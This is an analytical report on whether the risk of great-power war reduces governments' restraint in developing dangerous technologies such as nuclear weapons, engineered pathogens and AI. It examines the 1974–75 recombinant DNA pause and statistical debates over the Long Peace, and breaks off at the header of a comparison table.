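# How the Risk of Great-Power War Affects Restraint in Developing Transformative Technologies

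## The claim and the background it needs

The risk of war between great powers, the few states strong enough to defend worldwide interests against one another, may affect how carefully those states develop dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The usual argument is that when the great powers are at peace and expect to stay so, none of them feels much pressure to get a new technology before the others. This lets governments be cautious by testing for longer, accepting a weaker design because it is safer, or leaving a weapon unbuilt. On this account, a rising risk of war makes dangerous technologies more dangerous even if no war comes, because governments give up their caution while preparing for one.

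A rival claim holds that fear of war makes states careful. On this view, governments at ease with one another have little reason to spend effort on limiting weapons, and they act only after a crisis has shown them what a war would be like. Both sides can cite the Cold War, the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to about 1990. The two governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but after coming close to using them in 1962, they also set up a hotline and signed treaties on testing and missiles.

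The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns whether a state has room to be cautious and the second whether it has a motive to be. A state can have either without the other. If caution requires both, it might be most likely when a recent scare has been followed by calmer relations, which neither claim would predict alone.

Each step of the first claim can also fail. Peace among states does not stop companies from racing for customers or scientists from racing for credit, so some pressure to be first remains. Governments may also fail to use the room for caution that peace gives them. Trager (2022), in *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, writes that governments regulated dangerous technologies poorly in recent decades, many of which were calm by Cold War standards, and that great-power competition now makes improvement harder. Trager's earlier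 examples of peacetime limits are modest. The Washington Naval Treaty briefly restricted the size of warships, and proposals between the world wars to put air power under international control, which Winston Churchill favoured, came to nothing.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in the third step. A powerful new technology can itself raise the risk of war, because a state that sees its rival about to gain a large advantage may want to strike first. Tension and reckless development could then appear together even if the tension did not cause the recklessness. A historical case supports the claim only if there is evidence that officials dropped a precaution because of the rival.

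### Great powers, transformative technologies and the post-1945 order

There is no agreed list of great powers. *Great power conflict report*, published by the donor advisory organisation Founders Pledge, counts the United States and China, and potentially India and Russia. India is a candidate because of its expected growth, and Russia because of its nuclear arsenal and readiness to use force abroad. Russia's economy is only about a fifth the size of the American one after adjusting for prices, and Britain slightly outspent it on defence in 2021, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the career advice group 80,000 Hours.

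A transformative technology is one that could change the balance of power or the conditions of life worldwide. The term covers the atomic bomb but not a somewhat faster missile. Some transformative technologies, such as AI and biotechnology, could also bring great civilian benefits, so a state that holds back from developing them may give up medicines and economic growth as well as military strength.

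The post-1945 order is the set of arrangements that has framed relations among the great powers since the Second World War. It has five main parts:

- alliances, chiefly those of the United States, such as NATO and the treaty with Japan;
- institutions, above all the United Nations and its Security Council, where five states hold a veto;
- trade rules, which began with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 and now sit with the World Trade Organization;
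- nuclear deterrence, the expectation that a major attack on a nuclear-armed state or its allies could bring nuclear retaliation;
- norms against conquest, which the UN Charter expresses in its ban on using force against another state's territory.

These parts work by different means. Trade gives states something to lose, institutions give them somewhere to talk, and deterrence makes them afraid to attack. Some of the peace may therefore rest on fear, which makes it harder to contrast peace and fear as sources of caution. The parts can also fail separately. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke the norm against conquest, yet Russia and NATO have not gone to war.

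No two great powers have fought a direct war since 1945, or since 1953 if one counts the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. Historians call this the Long Peace, though the term covers only direct war between great powers. Great powers often fight indirectly, through allies and clients, as the political scientist Dani Nedal points out in *Risks from great power competition*, and people in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan had little peace during the Cold War. The claim about technology depends only on the absence of direct war, because it concerns what the strongest states fear from one another.

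### Rivalry, war risk and war

Writers on this subject often use "tension", "competition" and "conflict" as if they meant the same thing. Three conditions need separate names:

- **Rivalry** is sustained competition in which each state treats the other's gains as its own losses.
- **War risk** is the probability of direct fighting between great powers in a stated period.
- **War** is the fighting itself.

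The Cold War shows how much the risk of war can vary while a rivalry stays intense. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for four decades and never went to war with each other. The risk of war was probably highest in October 1962, when the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and the United States demanded their removal. On 27 October, the pilot of an American U-2 reconnaissance plane on a routine flight near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect him. He realized his mistake and turned back before the fighters met. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wrote to President Kennedy asking whether the flight was a provocation. In a quieter year, the same mistake would probably have led only to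 a diplomatic protest, even though the rivalry would have been much the same.

Unlike the crises, the arms build-up continued when relations eased in the 1970s. By 80,000 Hours' count, the world had about 300 nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 64,000 in 1986, and the total kept rising through the 1970s. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and accidental releases from its facilities killed dozens of people. In both cases, lower war risk did not bring restraint while the rivalry continued. This counts against any version of the claim in which lower risk is enough by itself.

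The three conditions probably affect caution in different ways. Rivalry makes coming second worse, whether or not anyone expects to fight. War risk means a weapon might be needed sooner, which is a reason to hurry, but it also makes the possible disaster vivid, which is a reason to stop. The competing claim is therefore mainly about war risk and applies little to rivalry itself. War itself brings emergency money and powers and cuts off most contact between the enemies.

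Clare's best-known device combines the three into one measure. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare asks the reader to imagine a "tension metre", like a thermometer for international relations. It would reach its maximum in a war such as the Second World War. It would read low for much of the nineteenth century after Napoleon's defeat, when the European powers mostly kept the peace on the continent, and again after the Soviet collapse. Clare then asks how much more worrying the coming decades would look with a high reading. The device makes it easy to see why danger might rise without a war. But a single reading cannot represent a period like the months after the Cuban crisis, when the rivalry was still deep but both leaders had become more careful because they had come close to war.

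### Who has made the argument

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the argument its most influential form in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, meaning events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Ord borrowed a method from public health, where researchers count deaths by disease but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking is called a risk factor because it contributes to several diseases, including cancer and heart disease. Ord argued that great-power war is also a risk factor because it raises the chance of catastrophe from several other sources.

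As a risk factor, great-power war contributes *R* − *R*₀ to existential risk, where *R* is the total risk of existential catastrophe this century and *R*₀ is the risk that would remain if great-power war were impossible. Ord put *R* at about one in six and thought that removing great-power war might reduce it by as much as a tenth, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. That would exceed the combined risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. These figures are one philosopher's considered guesses, and the subtraction does not separate the damage done by fighting from the damage done by preparing to fight. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk of nuclear war had grown because of the invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

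Clare's profile distinguishes three pathways from great-power conflict to lasting harm. Tension can worsen other dangers even without a war. A war can itself be the catastrophe if it escalates far enough. A war that humanity survives can still change institutions and the balance of power, and so change who makes decisions about later technologies. Clare estimates the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, but the first pathway does not depend on that estimate.

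His evidence for the first pathway is stronger on cooperation than on caution. In 2022 China broke off climate talks with the United States in protest at American conduct over Taiwan. After the invasion of Ukraine that year, the Russian delegation reportedly held back efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. But he says only that states under pressure could neglect safety in their own laboratories, although this is central to the three-step claim.

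Clare had also written the earlier Founders Pledge report, which set out five routes to catastrophe:

1. the failure of global cooperation against some other danger;
2. a technological disaster;
3. nuclear war;
4. a totalitarian government that nobody can ever remove;
5. a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive a later shock.

The first two do not require fighting, and in the report's model, which used subjective estimates as inputs, most of the risk came from failed cooperation and from emerging technologies such as AI. When Clare built another model in 2022, he left out the effects of tension short of war because he was too unsure of how they worked. This omission weakens any case for the three-step claim that relies on his numbers.

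William MacAskill, another philosopher and a close colleague of Ord's, went further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In his view, futures in which the great powers fight "a hot or cold war" account for most of the danger to humanity. The word "cold" extends the claim to rivalry without fighting. *'Longtermism' Movement Misses the Importance of War*, published in Scientific American, objected that MacAskill gives war too little attention apart from this concern with the great powers. Wars of every size kill people and drive them from their homes, and preparing for them costs the world more than $2 trillion a year. The objection is fair as a judgement of priorities, but it doesn't refute MacAskill's claim about where most of the risk comes from.

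MacAskill's sentence was the starting point for Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, published jointly with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The report argues that competition leads governments to race for military superiority, grow paranoid about their rivals' intentions and build secretive bureaucracies, each of which may raise the risk of catastrophe. It examines seven effects, grouped by whether they make war more likely, make accidents more likely or spread dangerous technologies more widely. It finds that past competition sped up transformative technologies and even brought some into existence. It predicts that fiercer competition would raise the risk from most of the routes to disaster.

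But it also acknowledges that the size of these effects is very uncertain, as is the direction of some of them, so competition might sometimes make the world safer. Clare has suggested that states that fear attack may invest in defences that also protect against accidents, and that a divided world is less likely to adopt the same mistaken policy everywhere at once. Both seem plausible. For example, a government that builds up vaccine production because it fears a biological attack will be better prepared for a laboratory leak.

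Ord, MacAskill and Clare all belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and they draw on one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four or five separate publications would suggest. Others have reached similar views from different starting points. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argues in *A Vision and Policy Agenda for a Safer World* (2025) that rivalry has returned just as AI, microbiology and nuclear systems have become more dangerous than many people believe. He concludes that rivals should cooperate on those dangers anyway, which assumes that rivalry makes caution harder but not impossible. Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to scale back its military commitments abroad, warns that thinking in terms of great-power competition could prevent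 joint work on pandemics, climate change and AI. The warning suits its wider case but could still be right. In formal models of technology races, such as the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state's willingness to take risks depends on how hostile the competitors are and how far behind the laggard is.

AI is now the technology most often discussed in these terms, because many people expect it to decide the balance of power while its developers still cannot fully control it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the leader in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, will have a decisive military advantage, whereas a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can compensate elsewhere. A government that believes this has a strong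 reason to hurry. However, experts on a panel covered by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) cautioned against treating US competition with China as a simple or symmetric race.

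## What counts as restraint

In this report, restraint means choosing, because a technology is dangerous, to forgo it, delay it, limit it or make it safer, despite being able to build or use it and having reason to want it. Governments leave most conceivable weapons unbuilt, but usually for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as a design that may not work, a high cost or a lack of military interest. Counting these cases as restraint would make it seem common in both war and peace, and so make it harder to tell whether the risk of war reduces it.

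### Five kinds of restraint

Restraint can come at any point between the first idea and the use of a finished weapon. It takes five main forms:

- not developing a technology, or giving up its development, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969;
- delaying it until people understand the danger better;
- adding a safety margin, which means going ahead but accepting extra testing, lost time or weaker performance to lower the chance of disaster;
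- limiting use, as nuclear-armed states have done by not using a nuclear weapon in war since 1945;
- withholding knowledge, as a handful of physicists tried to do in 1939 when, according to Time's *Doomsday*, they asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

A state can practise one form of restraint while abandoning another. When President Nixon ended the American offensive biological programme, he promised only not to use chemical weapons first, according to Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*. Toxins did not fit neatly into either category, because they are poisons that come from living things but that chemists can also make. Nixon took several more months to end military research on them. In the Second World War the main powers stockpiled gas but did not use it on the European battlefields. Several of the physicists who wanted secrecy in 1939 later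 helped build the atomic bomb.

Rivalry should affect these forms of restraint differently. As relations worsen, a government may guard its knowledge more closely but become less willing to leave a weapon unbuilt. Secrecy counts as restraint only when it is meant to keep a danger from spreading, not when a state hides a discovery to stay ahead of its rivals.

### A four-part test

A case counts as restraint if it meets four conditions:

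1. The actor could have gone ahead.
2. It had reason to.
3. It declined, at least for a time or in part.
4. It declined because of the danger.

The conditions rule out several things that look like restraint from outside. A state whose engineers tried and failed to build a weapon could not have gone ahead, and a state with no interest in a weapon had no reason to build it. If a rival bombs a state's reactor, the rival made the choice, not the state. A finance ministry that cancels a missile to save money does choose to stop, but not because of the danger.

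Deterrence is harder to separate from restraint, because a deterred state also holds back out of fear. But it fears one enemy's retaliation, and it would go ahead if that enemy could no longer retaliate. A restrained state would still hold back, because it fears what the technology itself might do through an accident, its spread or a war that runs out of control. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes a similar distinction for nuclear weapons, arguing that a taboo on their use has reinforced deterrence and has also held states back where deterrence did not operate.

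The distinction is less clear when leaders fear escalation. A leader who worries that a limited strike would grow into a general nuclear war fears both the enemy's reply and a disaster for everyone. Only private records could show which fear decided the leader's choice, and often even they may not.

The condition that an actor had reason to go ahead is also hard to check, because few people record forgone benefits. The research group AI Impacts has tried to estimate them for technologies that people resisted despite large incentives. It puts the value of geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. It estimates that forgoing vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, cost a similar sum in total during COVID-19 and led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths. These figures are very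 rough, and they cover benefits to the world rather than to any one actor. Every country would share a cooler climate, so a single government has less reason to pay for geoengineering than the total suggests. Neither case involves a weapon, so they are weak evidence of how people behave when a rival might develop the technology first.

### Maas's survey of unbuilt technologies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, searched much more widely and collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, left it unbuilt or abandoned it after development. He distinguished cases where one actor decided alone, where several coordinated and where outsiders imposed the decision. He also rated, by his own judgement, how strong the restraint was and how far it might carry over to advanced AI. He called the list preliminary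 and wrote that many entries needed much more investigation.

Maas described some of the cases in an essay for Verfassungsblog, *Paths Untaken* (2022). The reasons vary widely. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed such an easy improvement. Bureaucratic infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons. Early investment in other kinds of AI may have held back neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. Governments gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. But Maas finds only "a few cases" in which restraint seems to have come from genuine concern about risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. Even some of those would fail the four-part test, because a state can keep a treaty for the sake of its reputation.

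Maas thinks the list is probably too short, because weapons that nobody built tend to be mentioned only in obscure footnotes. That seems right, but the list does not show how common restraint is, because he looked for technologies that people had held back and did not compile a matching list of those they built despite the danger. Many of his cases also concern only one country, and its pause may do little to slow a technology that others are still developing.

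Another objection is that many of the cases reflect economics or engineering. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to culture: buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Weak batteries are a simpler explanation. One could reply that range mattered because people wanted to tour, and that more buyers would have attracted more money for better batteries. But nobody gave up electric cars because they were dangerous, so the case does not count as restraint under either explanation. Maas accepts that some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, but he warns that hindsight makes it tempting to assume this of every abandoned project.

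Three of his other cases give different results.

For centuries, English investors did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Although they could have built the mills and stood to profit, this does not count as restraint because they were afraid of the law rather than the mills.

The American nuclear ramjet comes much closer to counting as restraint. This engine would have used a reactor to heat air and propel a cruise missile at low altitude over enormous distances. Engineers ran versions of it on the ground in Nevada in 1961 and 1964, so the United States could probably have gone further. Maas lists concern about risk among the reasons for giving up such projects, and the missile's unshielded reactor would have irradiated people beneath its path, including allies. But ballistic missiles could already reach the same targets faster, so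 the government had only a weak reason to continue when it cancelled the project in 1964.

Radiological weapons, or "death dust", would have scattered radioactive material over a city or battlefield. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned them. Atomic bombs already offered far greater destruction, so this does not show that the three governments lost interest because of the danger. The idea has also come back. The *Introduction for Death Dust*, from Stanford University Press, compares the early proposals with a giant nuclear-powered torpedo packed with radioactive waste, which appeared on slides at a meeting between Russian defence officials and President Putin. A state that abandons a weapon because it has little use for it may pursue it again when its needs change.

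### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

The pause in recombinant DNA research passes the test more clearly than any of these. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

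Other scientists soon made the work much easier. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had joined two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, and put the combination into *E. coli*. Biologists who heard Boyer describe the method at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed history of what followed. Fredrickson was not a neutral observer, since he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, while it wrote the later rules.

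In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Boyer and Cohen, asked scientists throughout the world to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The group asked scientists only to weigh carefully any experiments with ordinary animal DNA, and other research in molecular biology continued.

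The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop experiments he had already begun. The French government imposed a similar pause through its review of research grants, and Britain's Medical Research Council set up a working party. But the pause relied largely on scientists' word, and the claim of universal compliance can apply only to laboratories that worked openly.

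The pause lasted a little over seven months. On 24 February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should come next. The British biologist Sydney Brenner proposed a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority agreed. Four or five people then opposed the full statement of safeguards. They included Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the original appeal.

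Safety margins replaced the delay. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and the NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving. They also set three levels of biological containment, the middle of which required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, so the safety margins lasted several times as long as the delay.

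The pause meets all four conditions. Boyer and Cohen had shown that the technique worked, and scientists had strong reasons to continue, since credit goes to whoever publishes first. They stopped because they feared making a new disease. The dangers later proved to be small, but the test depends on what people believed when they chose.

Motives for the later rules were more mixed. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and regulation. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that the scientists accepted limits because they feared harsher federal rules. Some still faced a political fight. According to Distillations magazine, Berg told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". Scientists who expect a similar fight may hesitate to announce the next hazard.

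### Détente, civilian control and the Soviet delegates

Détente, the easing of Soviet–American relations in the early 1970s, probably helped indirectly. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed the scientists to regard weapons as a settled matter. In an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's *Biological War* (2026), Berg recalls that they did not discuss biological warfare at Asilomar, and his colleague David Baltimore says that they believed, "somewhat naively", in a treaty that everyone obeyed. Both men were speaking long afterwards, and neither credits détente, but Fredrickson's account is consistent with their recollections. He records worries about cancer, epidemics, lawsuits and lost research, but no argument that a pause would let the Soviet Union get ahead.

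There is stronger evidence that civilian control played a part. The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules. One scientist from an Army research institute and another from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory attended Asilomar, but the armed forces did not run the process. Nixon had already ended the offensive biological programme, so presumably no American weapons office was pressing to go ahead.

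The Soviet Union enjoyed the same détente, but conditions there were very different. It sent five scientists to Asilomar, and their spokesman, Alexander Bayev, endorsed the consensus. Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their secret germ-weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Cobb writes that members of the delegation were involved in the programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that Soviet biologists promoted genetic engineering as a weapon partly because military uses were the surest way to fund their neglected field. American biologists, by contrast, depended on a civilian agency that could make caution a condition of funding.

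The scientists at Asilomar were therefore cautious partly because they did not know about the Soviet programme. If it had been public knowledge, some of them would probably have argued that waiting was too dangerous for the United States, and the pause would have been harder to defend. Their case fits the claim that peace allows caution, but their caution depended on what they believed about the Soviet Union rather than on what it was doing.

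## How likely great-power war is, and what has kept the peace

If peace gives governments room to be cautious, it matters how long the peace is likely to last. The simplest estimate comes from counting past wars. The political scientist Jack Levy identified ten "general wars" in the last 500 years, or two a century, which implies a 2% chance in any one year. At that rate, the chance of going 80 years without one is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%.

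80,000 Hours puts the chance of at least one great-power war in the next 80 years at roughly 80%, but warns that the model behind this figure is very simple. By the same model, if the risk did not change in 1945, there was only about a 20% chance that luck would produce a peace as long as the present one.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last. Neither assumption is quite true, since 1962 was more dangerous than 1972 and the Second World War grew partly out of the First. The result also depends on which wars count. Levy counted only wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers and killed more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. A war between only the United States and China would not qualify, so 2% a year is probably too low for the wars that worry governments now. But the seven studies of general war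 that Levy reviewed average 1.5 wars a century. At that rate, the chance of an 80-year peace by luck rises to about 30%.

Long gaps between wars are also less surprising over a long history. If ten wars fell at random over 500 years, at least one gap of 80 years or more would be almost certain. Europe went 99 years without a general war, from Napoleon's defeat in 1815 to the outbreak of the First World War in 1914, though some of the great powers fought one another during that time. An optimist in 1913 could have made much the same case for a lasting peace that people make today.

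### The dispute over the Long Peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis introduced the term "long peace" in 1986, according to *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), a statistical study of war sizes since 1816. Gaddis argued from Cold War history, rather than statistics, that nuclear weapons and the division of the world between two superpowers had made the international system more stable. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued more broadly that violence had declined over the long run. He collected death tolls for wars and atrocities over many centuries and divided them by the world's population at the time.

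Pinker's measure divides war deaths by world population, which makes old wars look much larger relative to recent ones. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed perhaps 13 million people when the world held about 240 million. Scaled to the population of 2015, that is about 390 million deaths, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, object that this scaling inflates old wars and so creates an apparent decline. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, adds that the method makes sense only if violence rises in proportion to population everywhere, so that population growth in Canada, for example, would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Pinker's measure is still useful for judging one person's risk of dying in a war, but it is a poor guide to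 whether states have become less likely to fight.

A more serious difficulty is that war sizes have a heavy tail, meaning a few wars are far larger than the rest. In the widely used Correlates of War database, which begins in the early nineteenth century, the median war between states killed about 8,000 soldiers, while the mean was 334,000. The Second World War accounts for more than half of the battle deaths in all 95 wars.

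Clauset finds that the larger wars fit a power law, under which each tenfold increase in size makes a war at least that large about a third as likely. He compares this to a country where the average height is 1.7 metres, but most people are 17 centimetres tall and one is as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones and might conclude that giants no longer existed. Similarly, decades without a huge war are normal even if the underlying danger has not changed.

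To test whether the Long Peace could be luck, Clauset took the 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003 and classed the top quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. A large war began every 6.2 years on average before 1940 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated many alternative histories by keeping the real starting dates and giving each war a random size from the historical list. About 62% of the simulations contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. By his calculation, the post-war pattern would have to continue for about a century after 2003 before one could tell it apart from luck. The same model gives a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years.

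This 62% is consistent with the 20% from the base rate because the two figures are probabilities of different events. Clauset estimated the chance that a quiet stretch, with up to five large wars, would occur anywhere in the record. The base-rate calculation gives the chance of no general war in one particular period.

Cirillo and Taleb used a much longer record of 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, including civil wars and mass killings by some dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came an average of 93 years apart, and the gaps varied widely, so sixty years without another is weak evidence of change. They also used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare and very large events, to estimate the average death toll of major conflicts, allowing for disasters that could happen but have not. Their main estimate was about twice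 the historical average. In their abstract, they present the results as contradicting the Long Peace, but in the paper itself they reach the more defensible conclusion that the data are not evidence for or against a lasting change.

In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states fight. He counted the cases in which two states used force against each other and divided by the number of pairs that might plausibly fight, giving more weight to neighbours and great powers. He used an algorithm to find years when this rate changed by more than chance would explain. By this measure, states fought more often during the Cold War than in any other period since 1800 except the world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to about its level in the late nineteenth century. Braumoeller also found no strong trend in how deadly wars become once they start.

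*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) is the main statistical reply. It develops and tests methods for finding changes in heavy-tailed data, and detects shifts in the 1830s and around 1910, 1950 and 1994. The record is therefore long enough to show some changes. But the shifts around 1910 and 1950 may mean only that the period between them, which included both world wars, was exceptionally violent and that the world then returned to normal.

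Most of this evidence concerns wars in general, and great-power wars are too few to test separately. Suppose the annual risk fell from 2% to 1% in 1945. The chance of 80 years of peace would then have been 45%, compared with 20% if the risk had stayed at 2%. The peace is therefore only a little more than twice as likely if the risk fell as if it didn't. This should make anyone who already had good reasons to expect a fall more confident, but it gives a sceptic little reason to change their mind.

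Clare reasoned this way in 2022, starting with 65% confidence that the risk had stayed constant and 35% that war had become much rarer. Because 77 years of peace was more likely if war had become rarer, he ended with 35% confidence in constant risk and 65% in rarer war. Weighting the two theories by these new probabilities gave him a 45% chance of a major great-power war by 2100. Other reasonable starting points gave estimates between 35% and 55%.

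### Forecasts and fighting in 2025 and 2026

In a later estimate, from 2023, Clare put the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, but he used a lower threshold. He counted any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side, which would include a serious border war between China and India. He thinks a third world war is much less likely.

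Public forecasts have moved in different directions since then. On Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of thousands of volunteers, the forecast for *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* rose from 20% in March 2023 to 22% in 2026. To count, a war would have to kill more than 10 million people and involve countries with over 30% of the world's output or half its population. On the same site, the forecast for AlyssaStevens's question *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021) fell from 20% in June 2023 to 13.5% in November 2025. For comparison, a constant 2% annual risk of general war would give a 38% chance of one between 2026 and 2050.

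Foreign policy experts appear gloomier. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 447 strategists and forecasters by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected a world war, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts, within ten years, compared with 40% in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025). Of those who expected such a war in the newer survey, 43% thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Of all respondents, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50% two years earlier.

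These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 40% of respondents think a war slightly more likely than not and the rest think it very unlikely, the average forecast will be well below 40%. The answers also seem unstable. In one year, the share expecting somebody to use a nuclear weapon within a decade fell from 48% to 22%, while the share expecting a world war hardly changed. Nearly a fifth of respondents must therefore expect a world war between the great powers without any nuclear use, which seems optimistic. It is also unclear whether experts are better at forecasting such a war. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* reports that expertise gave no advantage on some topics even in shorter-range forecasts, and that accuracy on those topics fell faster over longer time horizons.

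The recent increase in fighting between states is easier to establish. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of the latest figures from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, counts eight armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. They included fighting between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan, but no two great powers fought each other directly. A conflict needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to be counted, so some of these were far smaller than the wars in Clauset's data. The largest, between Russia and Ukraine, killed at least 94,700 people in 2025, about 62% of all battle deaths worldwide. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that surveyed experts in November 2025, warns that norms against aggression are weakening fast.

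Small conflicts matter because it is hard to tell which will grow. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, compared battle deaths from one year to the next in wars between 1946 and 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall of the same size. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, but wars between states carried a continuing risk of escalation. But the evidence on wars between states is limited to 97 year-to-year changes from 18 conflicts. Nuclear-armed states may be more careful. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, and stopped well short of a large war both times.

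### Five explanations of the peace

Statistics cannot settle whether the risk of great-power war has fallen, so the case that it has depends largely on whether there is a good reason to expect a decline. The strongest candidate is nuclear deterrence, which applies directly to the states most able to fight a world war and makes starting one look suicidal. Most scholars think it greatly reduces the chance of war between nuclear-armed states, though it does not prevent crises or skirmishes.

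Deterrence also makes any war that happens worse. Clare points out that if nuclear weapons make great-power war ten times less likely but ten times as deadly, peace lasts longer but the expected number of deaths stays the same. He considers both figures plausible.

Trade gives states another reason to avoid war, because fighting would cut them off from customers and suppliers. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated that moving two countries from very low to very high economic interdependence reduces the risk of a deadly dispute between them by 32%. But most deadly disputes never become wars. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* repeated an earlier analysis of such disputes, looking at wars instead, and found no effect from trade. Wars are so rare that this method could easily miss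 a modest benefit. Trade cannot be the main explanation for peace between great powers, because it was at a record high just before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union never fought despite trading very little.

Democracies almost never fight one another, and their share of the world's countries has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half. This helps explain why western Europe has been peaceful, but not why the United States did not fight the Soviet Union. It also gives no reason to expect peace with China or Russia now.

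International institutions give governments a place to negotiate and make it easier to punish an aggressor. Russett and Oneal found that shared membership in these institutions reduced conflict, but by less than trade or democracy did. Institutions probably have even less effect on the great powers, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto action by the UN Security Council.

The remaining explanation is American predominance. In a comment on the survey by Aylward and colleagues, the former Pentagon official Matthew Kroenig credits the American-led order with eighty years free of great-power war. He adds that the world was safest in the 1990s and 2000s, when the United States had no equal. The timing roughly fits the shift that Fagan and colleagues found around 1994 and the fall that Braumoeller found around 2000. But the peace had already lasted more than four decades before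 the 1990s, and for much of that time the Soviet Union could have destroyed the United States. If predominance does matter, the outlook is poor, because only 7% of the survey's respondents expect the United States to be the world's dominant power in 2036.

The explanations have different implications for technology, because some of them would reduce rivalry and others would only stop it from turning into war.

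| Explanation | Likely effect on rivalry | Likely effect on dangerous technologies |
|---|---|---|
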